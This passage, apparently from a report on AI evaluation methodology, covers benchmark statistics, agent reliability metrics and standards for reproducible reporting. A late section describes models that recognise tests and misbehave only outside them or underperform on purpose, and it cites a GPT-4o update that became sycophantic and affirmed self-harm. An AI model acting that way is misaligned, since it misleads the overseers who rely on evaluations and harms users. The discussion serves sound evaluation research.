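where p is the score and n is the number of questions. If a model scores 80% on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 198) = 0.028, or 2.8 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, which is about 5.6 points, so it runs from 74.4% to 85.6%. Halving that margin would take four times as many questions.

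Some readers may care only about those 198 questions. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards agency NIST, calls a model's performance on a fixed set of questions its benchmark accuracy, and its performance on all similar questions its generalized accuracy. The formula above suits generalized accuracy. It overstates the uncertainty in benchmark accuracy, which comes only from variation between runs because the questions are fixed. Two models can therefore differ clearly on the benchmark without differing clearly on the wider pool of similar questions. Claims about progress in science or programming are nearly always about the wider pool.

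The formula also assumes that the questions are a fair sample. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks and found that only 17.1% used random sampling for even some of their questions. Many used whatever questions were easy to get. A confidence interval doesn't account for this bias, so it usually understates the real uncertainty.

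### Does one model beat another?

The margin of error is wider for a difference between two models, because both scores are uncertain. If the two samples are independent,

SE of the difference = √(SE_A² + SE_B²)

If two models both score around 80% on 198 questions, the standard error of the difference between their scores is 4.0 points. The 95% margin is 7.9 points either way, so a 5-point lead could easily be due to chance.

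An evaluator can measure the gap between two models more precisely if both answered the same questions. Suppose models A and B take a 200-question test. Both get 150 right and both get 20 wrong, while A alone gets 10 right and B alone gets 20. B leads by 85% to 80%. Treating the scores as two separate samples gives a margin of error of 7.4 points on that 5-point lead. But the models tied on 170 questions, so only the other 30 show a difference between them. Comparing the models question by question narrows the margin to 5.3 points, which still leaves the lead just short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

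The general formula for a paired comparison is

SE of the difference = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B)

where r is the correlation between the two models' marks. It is usually positive because models tend to find the same questions hard. If r is 0.5 and the two standard errors are equal, the difference has the same margin as a single score, or 5.6 points in the GPQA example. This improvement costs nothing to run, but it requires both models' marks on each question, or at least the correlation between them. Miller recommends that developers publish the paired differences along with their standard errors and correlations.

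Counting wins across benchmarks can also be misleading. In one of Miller's invented examples, a model called Dreadnought beats its rival, Galleon, by about 3 points on each of two benchmarks and loses by 2.5 on a third. Galleon's win, on a benchmark with 5,000 questions, is the only clear result, because Dreadnought's two wins are within the margin of error. A developer who reports many comparisons also risks mistaking chance differences for real ones. If two equally good models take 20 independent tests, there is a 64% chance that at least one test will show a "significant" difference at the 5% level.

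OpenAI, for example, claimed that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam. The two scores covered 122 and 113 tasks. If each model had one attempt per task, graded pass or fail, and both scored between 20% and 80%, the margin of error would be at least 7 points, even with a paired comparison and a correlation of 0.5 between the models' results. Several attempts per task or partial credit would narrow it.

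### How many questions are enough?

Before paying for a test, an evaluator can work out the smallest difference it is likely to detect. This is called power analysis. For a paired comparison, the number of questions needed is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V / d²

where d is the difference to detect and V is the variance of the difference between the two models' marks on a single question. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size d.

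Suppose both models score about 80% and their marks have a correlation of 0.5. Each model's marks have a variance of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, so V is 0.16 + 0.16 − 2 × 0.5 × 0.16, which is also 0.16. Detecting a 3-point gain then requires 7.85 × 0.16 / 0.03², or about 1,400 questions. Without pairing, it would take about 2,800. Detecting a 1-point gain takes nine times as many questions, or about 12,600 with pairing.

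The same assumptions give the smallest difference that some familiar benchmarks can detect when each model has one attempt per question.

| Benchmark | Questions or tasks | Smallest gain it would detect 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench Hard | 45 | 16.7 points |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 8.0 points |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 5.0 points |
| MMLU | 14,000 | 0.9 points |

The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose by 6 points in the six months before OpenAI stopped using it, only slightly more than the smallest gain the benchmark could reliably detect. Agent benchmarks have the fewest tasks, so they are the least able to detect small gains.

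Miller suggests that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000 questions, based on an example that works out to 969. The example contains an arithmetic error, and its stated assumptions give about 730. Those assumptions are generous, however, because they leave out all variation between runs.

Tuning prompts and settings on separate questions from those used for the final score is good practice, but it can leave too few questions to score. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (NAAIMES, 2026), the international network's guidance for evaluators, suggests using 70–80% of a benchmark for tuning and 20–30% for the final score. On GPQA Diamond, that would leave about 50 questions for the final score, and a score of 80% would have a margin of error of 11 points either way. The guidance calls these percentages a rule of thumb, and a small benchmark probably needs a different split or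 a separate source of questions for tuning.

Most benchmark papers don't report this kind of uncertainty. Bean and colleagues found that 16.0% of the 445 papers they reviewed, or about 71, used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The papers appeared at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, so the figure may not apply to developers' own release reports or to practice since then. Reviewers who coded the same paper agreed only moderately, but the share is so low that some disagreement wouldn't change the conclusion.

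### Related questions and repeated runs

A large benchmark may contain less information than its size suggests. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. A model that misunderstands a passage is likely to get several of the questions about it wrong, so those answers are not independent evidence. Statisticians call each group of related questions a cluster and calculate a larger standard error to allow for the overlap. No adjustment is needed if the answers within a cluster are unrelated, but if they are all the same, the whole cluster counts as one question.

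Miller calculated both versions of the standard error for Anthropic models. On DROP, the standard error roughly tripled, from 0.44 to 1.34 points, so the 9,622 questions gave only about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones would. On MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, the standard error rose from 0.86 to 1.62. On RACE-H, another reading test, it rose by only a tenth.

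Running the same questions again helps in a different way. The variance of a score has two parts:

variance = (variation between questions + variation between runs / K) / n

where K is the number of runs per question. More runs shrink only the second part. However many times a model answers 198 questions, they remain 198 questions, and a different 198 might have been easier or harder.

Miller works this out for a benchmark where the model's chance of answering each question correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100%. Variation between runs then accounts for two-thirds of the variance. Two runs per question reduce the total variance by a third, four by a half and six by five-ninths. If GPQA Diamond had the same split, six runs would cut the standard error in the example above from 2.8 to 1.9 points, but more runs could never bring it below 1.6. Each extra run costs as much as the first but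 reduces the error by less, so at some point the money is better spent on new questions.

Tests differ in how much scores vary between questions and how much they vary between runs of the same question. NIST's *New Report*, which summarises the work of Keller and colleagues, compares two sets of reasoning problems on which models averaged about 83%, one involving simple tables and the other judging whether an argument is logically valid. On the table problems, models were more consistent between runs, but their success varied more between questions. Extra runs would therefore help more on the logic problems, and extra questions more on the table problems.

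Keller and colleagues estimated the two kinds of variation with a mixed model, a type of regression that gives each question its own difficulty. Using results from 22 AI models, they got narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than with averaging alone, but they had to make more assumptions. UK AISI's *HiBayES* is a similar framework that can handle complex agent evaluations.

Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to remove the variation between runs, even though it needs fewer runs. Suppose a model answers true-or-false questions, and its chance of being right is spread evenly between one-third and 1. Its average score is 67%. At a temperature of zero it always gives its likelier answer, so it gets every question above one-half right and the rest wrong. This raises its score to 75% and makes the variance between questions about five times as large. NAAIMES also notes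 that outputs can still vary at a temperature of zero because of how the host processes requests.

### Succeeding every time

Two customer-service agents can have the same average of six requests handled in ten, even if one fails on the same four every time and the other fails unpredictably on any of the ten.

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds on all of k attempts at the same task, averaged over tasks. (The similar-looking pass@k is the chance that at least one attempt succeeds.) The agents had to help simulated customers while following a company's rules, such as an online shop's rules on returns. The best agent, which used GPT-4o, succeeded on 61% of attempts at the 115 shop tasks, but its chance of succeeding on all eight attempts at a task was less than 25%.

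If the agent had a 60% chance of success on every attempt at every task, it would succeed eight times in a row on only 1.7% of tasks (0.6⁸). If it always succeeded on the same 60% of tasks and always failed on the rest, the figure would be 60%. A result near 25% means that the tasks differ a lot in difficulty for the agent. For example, the agent might always complete 24% of tasks, never complete 16%, and succeed six times in ten on the remaining 60%. Its average would then be 60% (24 + 0.6 × 60), its rate for succeeding on all eight attempts 25%, and its rate for succeeding at least once in eight 84%. An evaluator could truthfully report any of these three numbers as the agent's score.

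Another language model played the customers and worded their requests differently each time, which caused some of the variation. Real customers vary too, so the test is realistic in this respect, but it doesn't isolate the agent's own inconsistency.

GPT-4o is an old model, but newer ones show similar gaps. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) tests multi-stage data analysis. On one group of 48 tasks, GLM-5.3-Flash got every decision right in at least one of three attempts for 54% of the tasks, and in all three attempts for 31%. GPT-6 Astra had no gap on another group of tasks. The gap also depends on how often an agent's tools fail. *Claw-Eval* (2026) made tools fail at random. As the failure rate rose from zero to 60%, the share of tasks that agents completed at least once in three attempts hardly changed, but the share they completed all three times fell sharply. For Claude Opus 4.6, the gap grew from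 9.9 to 20.5 percentage points.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) ran 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 five times on each task of two benchmarks. It concluded that reliability had improved much less than accuracy. Part of the evidence is a consistency score, (2p − 1)², where p is the agent's success rate on a task. The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, 0.36 if it succeeds four times in five, and 0 if it succeeds half the time.

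This score can fall as a model improves. If a model goes from never solving a hard task to solving it half the time, its score drops from 1 to 0. That may be one reason Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Someone deciding whether to let an agent work unsupervised would learn more from pass^k, which gives no credit for consistent failure.

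Repeating a task also doesn't test whether an agent can handle variations on it. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) gave agents ten versions of each type of office task, with different records and details. An agent that used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to operate websites succeeded on 78% of the versions, but succeeded on all ten for 48% of task types. A company would probably care more about reliability across versions than across repeats, since it rarely needs exactly the same job done twice.

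### Is progress speeding up?

A claim that progress is speeding up needs reliable measurements of several models over time, and it is particularly sensitive to errors in the newest measurements. METR's 50% time horizon is the best-known measure of this kind. In March 2026, METR published a note on how much its estimates depend on choices in the analysis.

| Source of uncertainty | Possible effect on 50% horizons |
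|---|---|
| Which tasks the suite contains | often a factor of 2 in either direction |
| Shape of the fitted curve | up to 35% lower for recent models |
| Errors in the human times | perhaps 30% lower for the best models, but anywhere from 0% to 60% |

The choice of tasks matters most. The suite's tasks fall into only about 80 families of similar tasks, so METR accounts for this clustering when it calculates its intervals. A few tasks can still have a large effect. About 15% of the tasks are public, and for most models METR got similar results without them. But leaving them out cut Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because the model did unusually well on five public AI research tasks. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained the model on any of the public tasks, and METR thinks the results are legitimate.

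The shape of the curve can cause a model's 50% horizon to fall when its results improve. When METR altered Opus 4.6's results so that the model succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours. The model's real failures on easy tasks had made the curve fall more gradually, so it reached 50% at a longer task length. When METR tested different curves on tasks it had left out of the fit, the best was one with the same slope for every model.

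The human times are also very uncertain. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts are within a factor of 3 of the task's true length, and that 80% of researchers' estimates are within a factor of 4. The tasks that appear longest are more likely to have times that are too high, which inflates the horizons of models that can solve them. To estimate the size of this effect, METR added more random error to the times, measured how far the horizons rose, and worked backwards to what they would be with no error. This correction lowered Opus 4.6's horizon to 7 hours 38 minutes. METR warns against relying on that number, because in its simulations the same amount of added error sometimes left the horizon unchanged and sometimes more than doubled it.

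Most of the alternatives stayed within METR's published confidence intervals, but those intervals are wide, and the errors mostly inflate the results of the newest models. METR estimates that errors in the human times made little difference to 50% horizons for models before Claude Opus 4.5. An error that inflates only the latest results makes progress appear to accelerate. If Opus 4.6's true horizon were 7 hours 38 minutes, the published figure would overstate progress by about 12 weeks, assuming a doubling time of 131 days.

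Acceleration is hard to detect this way, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose an evaluator has three models released a year apart, and each horizon could be wrong by a factor of 2 in either direction. At a doubling time of 131 days, the horizon doubles 2.8 times a year. The margin of error on one year's growth is 1.4 doublings, so the doubling time could be anywhere between about 90 and 260 days. Comparing the first year's growth with the second's combines the errors in all three horizons, which raises the margin to 2.4 doublings. Growth would have to rise from 2.8 to more than 5.2 doublings a year for the acceleration to be clear.

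METR is in a better position than this because it measures many models a year, and an error that affects all of them equally cancels out. But anyone who picks the date of a trend change after seeing the chart is more likely to find an acceleration that isn't there. Other measures can give stronger evidence. On Anthropic's index of benchmark results, for example, the confidence interval for the speed-up since October 2025 excludes the case of no speed-up, which is good evidence of acceleration on the kinds of task in the index.

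### Is a capability absent?

A single genuine success is enough to show that a model can do something. Failures prove much less. If a model fails on all n attempts at a task, the highest success rate that is still plausible, at 95% confidence, is

1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n when n is large

METR makes six attempts per task, and six failures in a row are compatible with a success rate of up to 39%. An evaluator would need about 300 attempts without a success to bring that limit down to 1%. Even a 1% success rate could be dangerous if an attacker can try repeatedly and easily tell when an attempt has worked, because 300 attempts would have about a 95% chance of at least one success.

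Bean and colleagues cite work by Phuong and colleagues, who ran tests repeatedly and found that the highest scores came from answers the models rarely gave, so the models could do the tasks but usually didn't. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes a similar pattern in Opus 4.6's results on 19 software tasks that METR estimated would take people more than eight hours. The model solved 14 of them at least some of the time but only four reliably. An employer would be more interested in how many tasks the model solves reliably, while a safety tester would be more interested in how many it can solve at all.

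Repeated failure at one task is also weak evidence that a model will fail at similar ones. A model that fails on ten randomly chosen tasks might still be able to do up to 26% of similar tasks, however many times it attempted those ten. These limits apply only to the evaluator's setup. Models solved some of AISI's hacking exercises only with very large token budgets, so an evaluator with a smaller budget could have repeated the test hundreds of times without seeing a success.

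## What would a reproducible report have to contain?

A finding that a model can or can't do something applies only to the setup that produced it. A reproducible report therefore has to describe the setup in enough detail for someone else to repeat the test. It should also include the model's answers and the marks they received. Without these, someone who repeated the test and got a different result couldn't tell why.

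### The model and the tasks

A report should identify the exact version of the model, since one name can cover several versions, as with Llama 3.2, and a developer can update a hosted model without renaming it. The report should also state the host, the test dates and any intermediary that passed on the requests. Otherwise a reader may blame the model for replies that the host cut off.

Reports of safety tests also need to state which safeguards were active. A low score on a test of chemical or biological abilities could mean that the model lacks the ability, that the evaluator failed to bring it out, or that safeguards blocked the answers. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting such tests, therefore requires this information.

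The report must give the benchmark's version number and list any changes to it. OpenAI's report on o3 used a version of ProtocolQA, a test about laboratory procedures, in which OpenAI had replaced the multiple-choice questions with open-ended ones to make the test harder and more realistic. Comparing the result with older multiple-choice scores would have made o3 look worse than it was.

Leaving out tasks can also change a score. OpenAI managed to run only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks for o3 and o4-mini. A model that solved 334 of those 477 would score 70%, but its score on all 500 could be anywhere from 66.8% to 71.4%, depending on how it did on the other 23. A report should list the missing tasks, explain why each is missing and state whether the evaluator excluded them before seeing the results.

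A reproducible report has to identify its questions by more than their task numbers. When Batzner and colleagues repeated an old test, the task numbers matched but the questions were different. Publishing a hash of each question, a short code computed from its text, would expose such a mismatch without revealing the question.

### The setup

The report should contain the full prompts, including any worked examples. Outsiders need them to re-run the test and to check whether the instructions give away answers, as one scaffold's instructions did in Kapoor and colleagues' tests.

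Anyone re-running the test also needs the harness and scaffold code, with the version of every software package it uses, because an updated package changed the questions in Batzner's re-run. *PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, cites an earlier study in which 17 of 24 benchmarks had no easy-to-run scripts for replicating their published results.

Sampling settings include the temperature, the reasoning level and any text that makes the model stop writing. Evaluators who don't know a setting should leave it blank instead of filling in the default, because a wrong value would mislead anyone trying to explain why they got a different score.

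For agents, the report should give the limits on tokens, time, memory and tools, and the number of runs that reached each limit. If only 1% of runs reached the token limit, a higher limit could hardly have helped, but if 30% did, the score is probably too low. Limits on tools matter because an agent with web access may find the solution online. NIST recommends that each benchmark have standard rules about what agents may use, which makes results easier to compare and cheating easier to catch.

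### The runs and the marks

A report should state how many runs the evaluator made, including any it discarded, and how it chose which ones to count. A developer who ran SWE-bench Verified five times and published only the best result would typically overstate the average by at least 1.7 points, given the variation between runs that Bjarnason and colleagues found on that benchmark.

If a model judge graded the work, the report needs the judge's version, prompt and settings, along with evidence that the judge is accurate. NAAIMES recommends checking automatic marks against human judgement on a representative sample. If people graded the work, the report needs to include who they were, what instructions they had and how often they agreed.

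The report should give a margin of error and explain how the evaluator calculated it, since treating related questions as independent can make the margin far too small. It should also give the cost in dollars and tokens, because two agents with the same score may differ tenfold in cost, and an outsider needs to budget for a re-run. The token count will stay useful for longer because prices fall quickly.

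To help readers judge contamination, the report should compare the date when the tasks became public with the end date of the model's training data. Usually only the developer can search that data for the tasks, and the report should describe any such search. Transcripts let outsiders look for cheating and broken software that the evaluator missed.

Finally, readers need to know who ran the test, who paid for it and who could block or edit the findings. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from the Canadian government department that houses the country's AI safety institute, recommends disclosing such interests so that readers can decide whether they want a second, independent test.

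The three kinds of check need different parts of this information.

| Item | Recomputing | Re-running | Replicating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version and host | no | yes | yes |
| Benchmark version and excluded tasks | yes | yes | yes |
| Prompts | no | yes | helpful |
| Harness and scaffold code | scoring code only | yes | description only |
| Sampling settings | no | yes | yes |
| Token, time and tool limits | no | yes | yes |
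| Number of runs and selection rule | yes | yes | yes |
| Grader | only to regrade answers | yes | grading criteria only |
| Answers and marks for each task | yes | for comparison | for comparison |

Replicating a result takes less of the original code than re-running it, because replication tests whether the result depends on that code, including any bugs in it. The table omits the margin of error, cost, contamination checks and funding because nobody needs them to produce a second score, although they help readers decide what the two scores mean.

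Evaluators could already report much of this in December 2024, when US AISI (2024) published a report on OpenAI's o1 with separate sections on the agent's design, the number and cost of attempts, uncertainty, sampling settings and transcript review.

### Forms, records and plans

Researchers have proposed several ways to standardise this information. One is Every Eval Ever, a format that Batzner and colleagues designed for their collection of results. Each record describes a single evaluation run in five blocks: who produced the result, the model and how the evaluator accessed it, the settings, the scores, and an optional record of each task. The scores block includes whether a higher number is better, because 0.31 would be a good score on a test of toxic language but a poor one on a programming test. Few fields are compulsory, since a stricter format would have excluded many existing results,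 so a record can follow the format and still lack the information needed to re-run the evaluation.

In *Eval Factsheets*, Bordes, Ross and colleagues (2025) use 27 questions to document a benchmark. In their sample sheet for HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, they warn that the tests are public and that the format of the prompt can change performance by 10%. Every report that uses HumanEval could refer to the same sheet, which would save evaluators a lot of writing.

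*EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) proposes a short card for each model that lists its benchmark scores, with the metric and type of prompt, along with safety results and outside risk assessments. Dhar and colleagues also want developers to name a team that will respond when someone challenges a result. The card they filled in for Qwen3-4B-Base, a small Chinese model, has no metric for six of its 11 benchmarks and no safety results.

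STREAM, the standard by McCaslin and colleagues, has 28 questions, some of which are alternatives for different kinds of test. It focuses more than the other standards on how developers interpret their results. Its questions cover what score would show that a model has or lacks a dangerous ability, how long staff had to consider the results before release, and whether they disagreed. A developer that has to name a threshold will find it harder to dismiss a high score later by calling the test too easy.

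The 2025 paper *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* compares STREAM with three developers' reports and notes that several developers already share many details with government institutes. Confidentiality is probably a bigger obstacle to publishing those details than the work of writing them down.

A report written after the test may still leave out unfavourable results. A developer could run 20 benchmarks and report only the best eight, in full detail. PREP-Eval uses preregistration to try to prevent this, as medicine and psychology do. The evaluator submits a plan to a time-stamped repository before collecting the main data, and the final report has to explain any changes to the plan. Carro and colleagues argue that a factsheet completed afterwards can "wash" questionable practices and give a false sense of quality.

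But an evaluator could secretly run the test first and register the plan later. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) avoids this by testing models that don't exist when the plan is registered. In March 2026 the researchers registered their datasets, 11 configurations, rules for reading and excluding answers, and a rule for which future models would qualify. They then tested the six models that qualified. In frontier testing, though, a plan made for today's models may give future models too few tokens or an unsuitable scaffold. An evaluator could address this by reporting results from both the registered setup and one tuned to the new model.

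The US government's contribution is NIST AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the initial public draft in January 2026 and invited comments until the end of March. The draft gives voluntary advice on choosing a benchmark, running it and reporting the results. In July, NAAIMES published guidance that builds on NIST AI 800-2 and still cited the initial draft.

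For their Evaluation Cards framework, Reuel and colleagues collected 730 recommendations from 52 papers, far more than any evaluator is likely to follow by hand. They argue that evaluators have never widely adopted forms they must fill in themselves, so their software gathers what is already public from several sources and shows what is missing. It also traces each score to a particular part of a benchmark. For example, it links a claim that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on "MATH" to the accuracy Artificial Analysis reported on the advanced questions in MATH-500, one version of the benchmark.

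| Proposal | What it describes | Main omission |
|---|---|---|
| Every Eval Ever | one evaluation run | whether the test suits its purpose |
| Eval Factsheets | a benchmark | the settings and results of a particular run |
| EvalCards | a model's results | host, token limit, number of runs, margin of error |
| STREAM | safety results and their interpretation | tests outside chemistry and biology |
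| PREP-Eval | a plan and later changes to it | a common data format for results |
| NIST AI 800-2 | recommended practice | tests other than automated benchmarks |
| Evaluation Cards | public information from several sources | anything evaluators haven't published |

These proposals mostly complement each other. Software can record the settings and scores of each run automatically, and more reliably than a person filling in a form. It can't record why an evaluator chose a benchmark or what result would have changed their mind. The evaluator needs to explain these in a short plan written in advance and a STREAM-style explanation of the result.

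### One score written out in full

Suppose a company's launch table contains the line "Model X, 78% on an agent benchmark". A full record might look like this, though all the values are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model and host | Model X, version of 14 October 2026, high reasoning level, developer's own API, tested 20–23 October |
| Benchmark | version 2.1, with 250 office tasks; 10 excluded before the test because their software no longer worked |
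| Prompts and code | complete prompts, harness, scaffold and a copy of the test environment, all public |
| Sampling | temperature 1; up to 64,000 tokens per reply |
| Limits | 10 million tokens and four hours per run; command line and file editor, no web access |
| Runs | five per task, 1,200 in total, none discarded; scaffold chosen from four by testing them on 40 other tasks |
| Result | 936 successes (78.0%); all five runs succeeded on 55% of tasks, at least one on 93% |
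| Score by budget | 61% at 1 million tokens, 72% at 3 million, 78% at 10 million |
| Grading | test programs for 180 tasks, a named model judge for 60; people rechecked 100 of the judge's 300 marks and found 6 wrong passes and 2 wrong failures |
| Uncertainty | 95% interval for similar tasks, 74.1% to 81.9% |
| Cost | $4,920 for the agent, $90 for the judge, $3,000 for human checking |
| Contamination | 79.3% on 180 public tasks, 74.0% on 60 private ones |
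| Transcripts | software flagged 38 runs; people read these and 60 others, found 9 cases of cheating and counted them as failures; transcripts of public tasks available |
| Who tested and paid | the developer; no outside check |

The score is still 78%, but a reader can now see how much it depends on the evaluator's choices. If the 10 excluded tasks counted as failures, the score would be 74.9%. The judge passed four more answers per hundred than the human checkers did, so over 300 answers it probably passed about 12 too many. Correcting for this would lower the score to about 77%.

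The record also allows a fairer comparison. Suppose a competitor's Model Y scored 74% with a limit of 3 million tokens. The launch table would show Model X four points ahead. But with the same limit Model X scored 72%, and a two-point difference is too small to show which model is better.

The lower score on private tasks could be a sign of contamination, but it could also be due to chance, because with only 60 private tasks, the margin of error on that 5.3-point gap is about nine points. The score was also still rising at 10 million tokens, so 78% may understate what Model X can do.

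### Tests that evaluators can't publish

Some of this information is hard to release safely. If an evaluator publishes its tasks, later models may be trained on them. ISED recommends keeping part of every benchmark private and comparing scores on the public and private parts. According to ISED, the private part has to be large, because developers can use released questions to generate similar ones for training.

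A third party can hold the private tasks so that developers never see them. NIST has started a voluntary programme of this kind, called AI Technology Evaluation (AITE). It tests models on unseen data in an isolated environment, according to NIST's *AITE Overview*. Outside experts can contribute datasets, and developers can submit models and compare them with others. MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* reports that the first tests cover models that work with images and text, on tasks in quantum science, genomics and public safety. The programme does not yet offer a general test of frontier agents.

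FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes another private test, DualChem, which Scale AI developed with the US government's testing centre. It has 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve good or bad purposes. Scale has tested about 30 models on it, and the best model answered roughly 67% of the questions correctly.

The disadvantage of private questions is that outsiders can't find mistakes in them. OpenAI discovered the broken tasks in SWE-Bench Pro only because it could read them. The best compromise is probably to publish a few typical questions at the start, let an independent reviewer inspect the rest, and release the full set once it is no longer useful for testing. Outsiders could then fully check the results on old models, though several years late.

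Even in a private test, the evaluator has to send the questions to the model, which often runs on the developer's computers. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that CAISI began working with OpenMined, a non-profit, on ways to evaluate AI while keeping data confidential. If such methods become practical, an evaluator could test a developer's model without either revealing its secrets to the other.

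Delayed release doesn't work for questions about making weapons, since the answers may be just as dangerous in five years. For these, McCaslin and colleagues propose that the developer leave sensitive details out of the public report, give them to an independent body such as a government AI institute, and include a statement from that body in the report. ISED similarly distinguishes between what the public, trusted institutions and the model's developer should see. The public version can still describe how experts wrote and checked the questions and include harmless examples.

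Sealed logs would make such a statement more useful. The evaluator would store every answer and mark in a file, publish a hash of the file on the day of the report, and let only auditors open it. If anyone later changed a mark, the hash would no longer match. The hash can't prove that the original file was accurate or complete, so an auditor should also re-run a sample of the tasks. The auditor's statement should specify whether the auditor read the report, recomputed the score or repeated the test, because these provide very different levels of assurance.

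### Models that change or disappear

An evaluator can publish everything and still be unable to repeat a test a year later because the developer has withdrawn the model. Archived outputs are the best protection because they let researchers recompute the score, apply a better grader or search for kinds of cheating that nobody knew about at the time. But testing larger token budgets or different scaffolds requires new attempts, which researchers can make only if the developer keeps the old version available to them.

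Evaluators replace benchmarks that become saturated, which causes a similar problem. SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* notes that successive tests can still form an unbroken record if they overlap. Evaluators have to run some of the same models on both tests while those models are still available.

Hosted models can also give different answers to identical requests. Computers round numbers during a calculation, so the order of the steps can slightly change the result, and that order may vary when a host processes many requests together. The difference is usually not visible, but when two words are almost equally likely, it can change which one the model picks, and everything after that word may change too. If each step of an agent's work had a 1% chance of turning out differently, two runs of 100 steps would diverge somewhere 63% of the time (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

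It is therefore unrealistic to expect identical text from most hosted models. A more sensible standard is for a re-run to score within the range that chance would explain. For Model X, a second set of five runs on the same 240 tasks should usually score within about 2.5 points of the first. This range is narrower than the interval in the record because it leaves out the variation between tasks. A re-run that scored 70% would point to a real difference, and the archived answers would help to locate it.

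### Consistent results can still be wrong

A test can give the same score every time and still measure the wrong thing. Evaluation researchers treat this as a question of validity, and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires model evaluations to demonstrate validity as well as reproducibility. STREAM is designed to assess only how clearly a developer reports its tests, so a bad test could do well on it if it is well documented.

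NTI (2026), describing an international working group on biological evaluations, distinguishes what an evaluation tests from what its findings can establish. An evaluation may test a model, a complete product, its safeguards or the effect of AI on what people can do. None of these measures biological risk directly, because the risk also depends on who would attempt an attack and what else they would need.

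DualChem is meant to assess how much a model would help a novice, but a model's accuracy is only indirect evidence of this. A novice might misunderstand a correct answer or fail to carry it out in a laboratory. Measuring the help directly would require comparing people with and without access to the model.

A test may also miss a problem that nobody thought to look for. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that in April 2025, OpenAI's evaluations failed to detect that an update to GPT-4o had made the model excessively sycophantic, meaning too eager to agree with users. The model affirmed some users' unhealthy behaviour, including self-harm. Repeating those evaluations would not have revealed the problem if none of them measured sycophancy.

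Efforts to improve reproducibility could make tests less valid. NAAIMES warns that automatic grading can lead evaluators to test abilities that are easy for machines to score. SecureBio argues that the most valid biological tests closely match a specific threat, so evaluators may have to keep them entirely private. If journals or regulators accepted only fully open tests, evaluators might replace a realistic private test with a less relevant public one.

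A model may also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars similarly detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution while they lasted. Laboratories could repeat the test and get the same clean result, even though the cars polluted far more on the road. Volkswagen's engineers did this deliberately, but an AI model could learn to behave differently in tests without anyone intending it.

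Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of situations it believes are real and never when it believes it is being tested. If it recognises 90% of an evaluator's tests, the evaluator will measure a misbehaviour rate of 0.5%, a tenth of the rate in real use. More runs would make that figure more precise but no more accurate. The same problem could affect tests of ability if a model deliberately did badly on tasks it recognised as tests.

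Publishing a test's tasks may make it easier for a model to recognise the test, since the tasks could appear in its training data. Reuel and colleagues put contamination and awareness of testing in the same group of issues for evaluators to address before they start.

A report could give some evidence of test awareness by stating how often the model wrote that it might be in a test and comparing its behaviour in those runs with the rest. Since a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, the evaluator should also try versions of the tasks that look more like ordinary use. The best comparison would be with records of real use, but the developer usually controls these and has to protect users' privacy. An outside evaluator would need access to enough of them, with personal details removed, to check whether the model behaves the same way with real users as it did in the tests.

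## Who could fund and require better reporting?

Evaluators know what a checkable record should contain, and software can fill in much of it. But preparing the record takes work that mostly benefits other people, so somebody has to pay evaluators to do it, refuse to publish results without the record, or require the record by law.

### Sharing results that somebody has already paid for

The cheapest option is to reuse the results of each evaluation. Hugging Face describes a developer paying to run a benchmark, an academic group paying to repeat part of it, an auditor paying to run it on the models it cares about, and a journalist paying to check the leaderboard. If four groups each spent $9,500 testing the same agent on PaperBench, the total would be $38,000. If the first group shared its full records and the others each re-ran only four of the 20 papers as a check, the total would be $15,200.

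Every Eval Ever, the database that collects evaluation results in one format, is meant to make this possible. Its software converts the logs of three common harnesses, so evaluators who use them don't have to fill in a form. Contributors can't change an accepted record, but they can add a corrected version, and the old one stays with a note attached. If two results conflict, the database keeps both.

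Batzner and colleagues estimated the cost of producing the database's roughly 230,000 results again. They assumed that each result came from 1,000 short questions and that using a model judge added 60% to the number of tokens.

| Assumption | Cost per result | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap model, no judge | $0.018 | about $4,000 |
| Mid-priced model with judge | $0.96 | about $221,000 |
| Expensive model with judge | $1.60 | about $368,000 |

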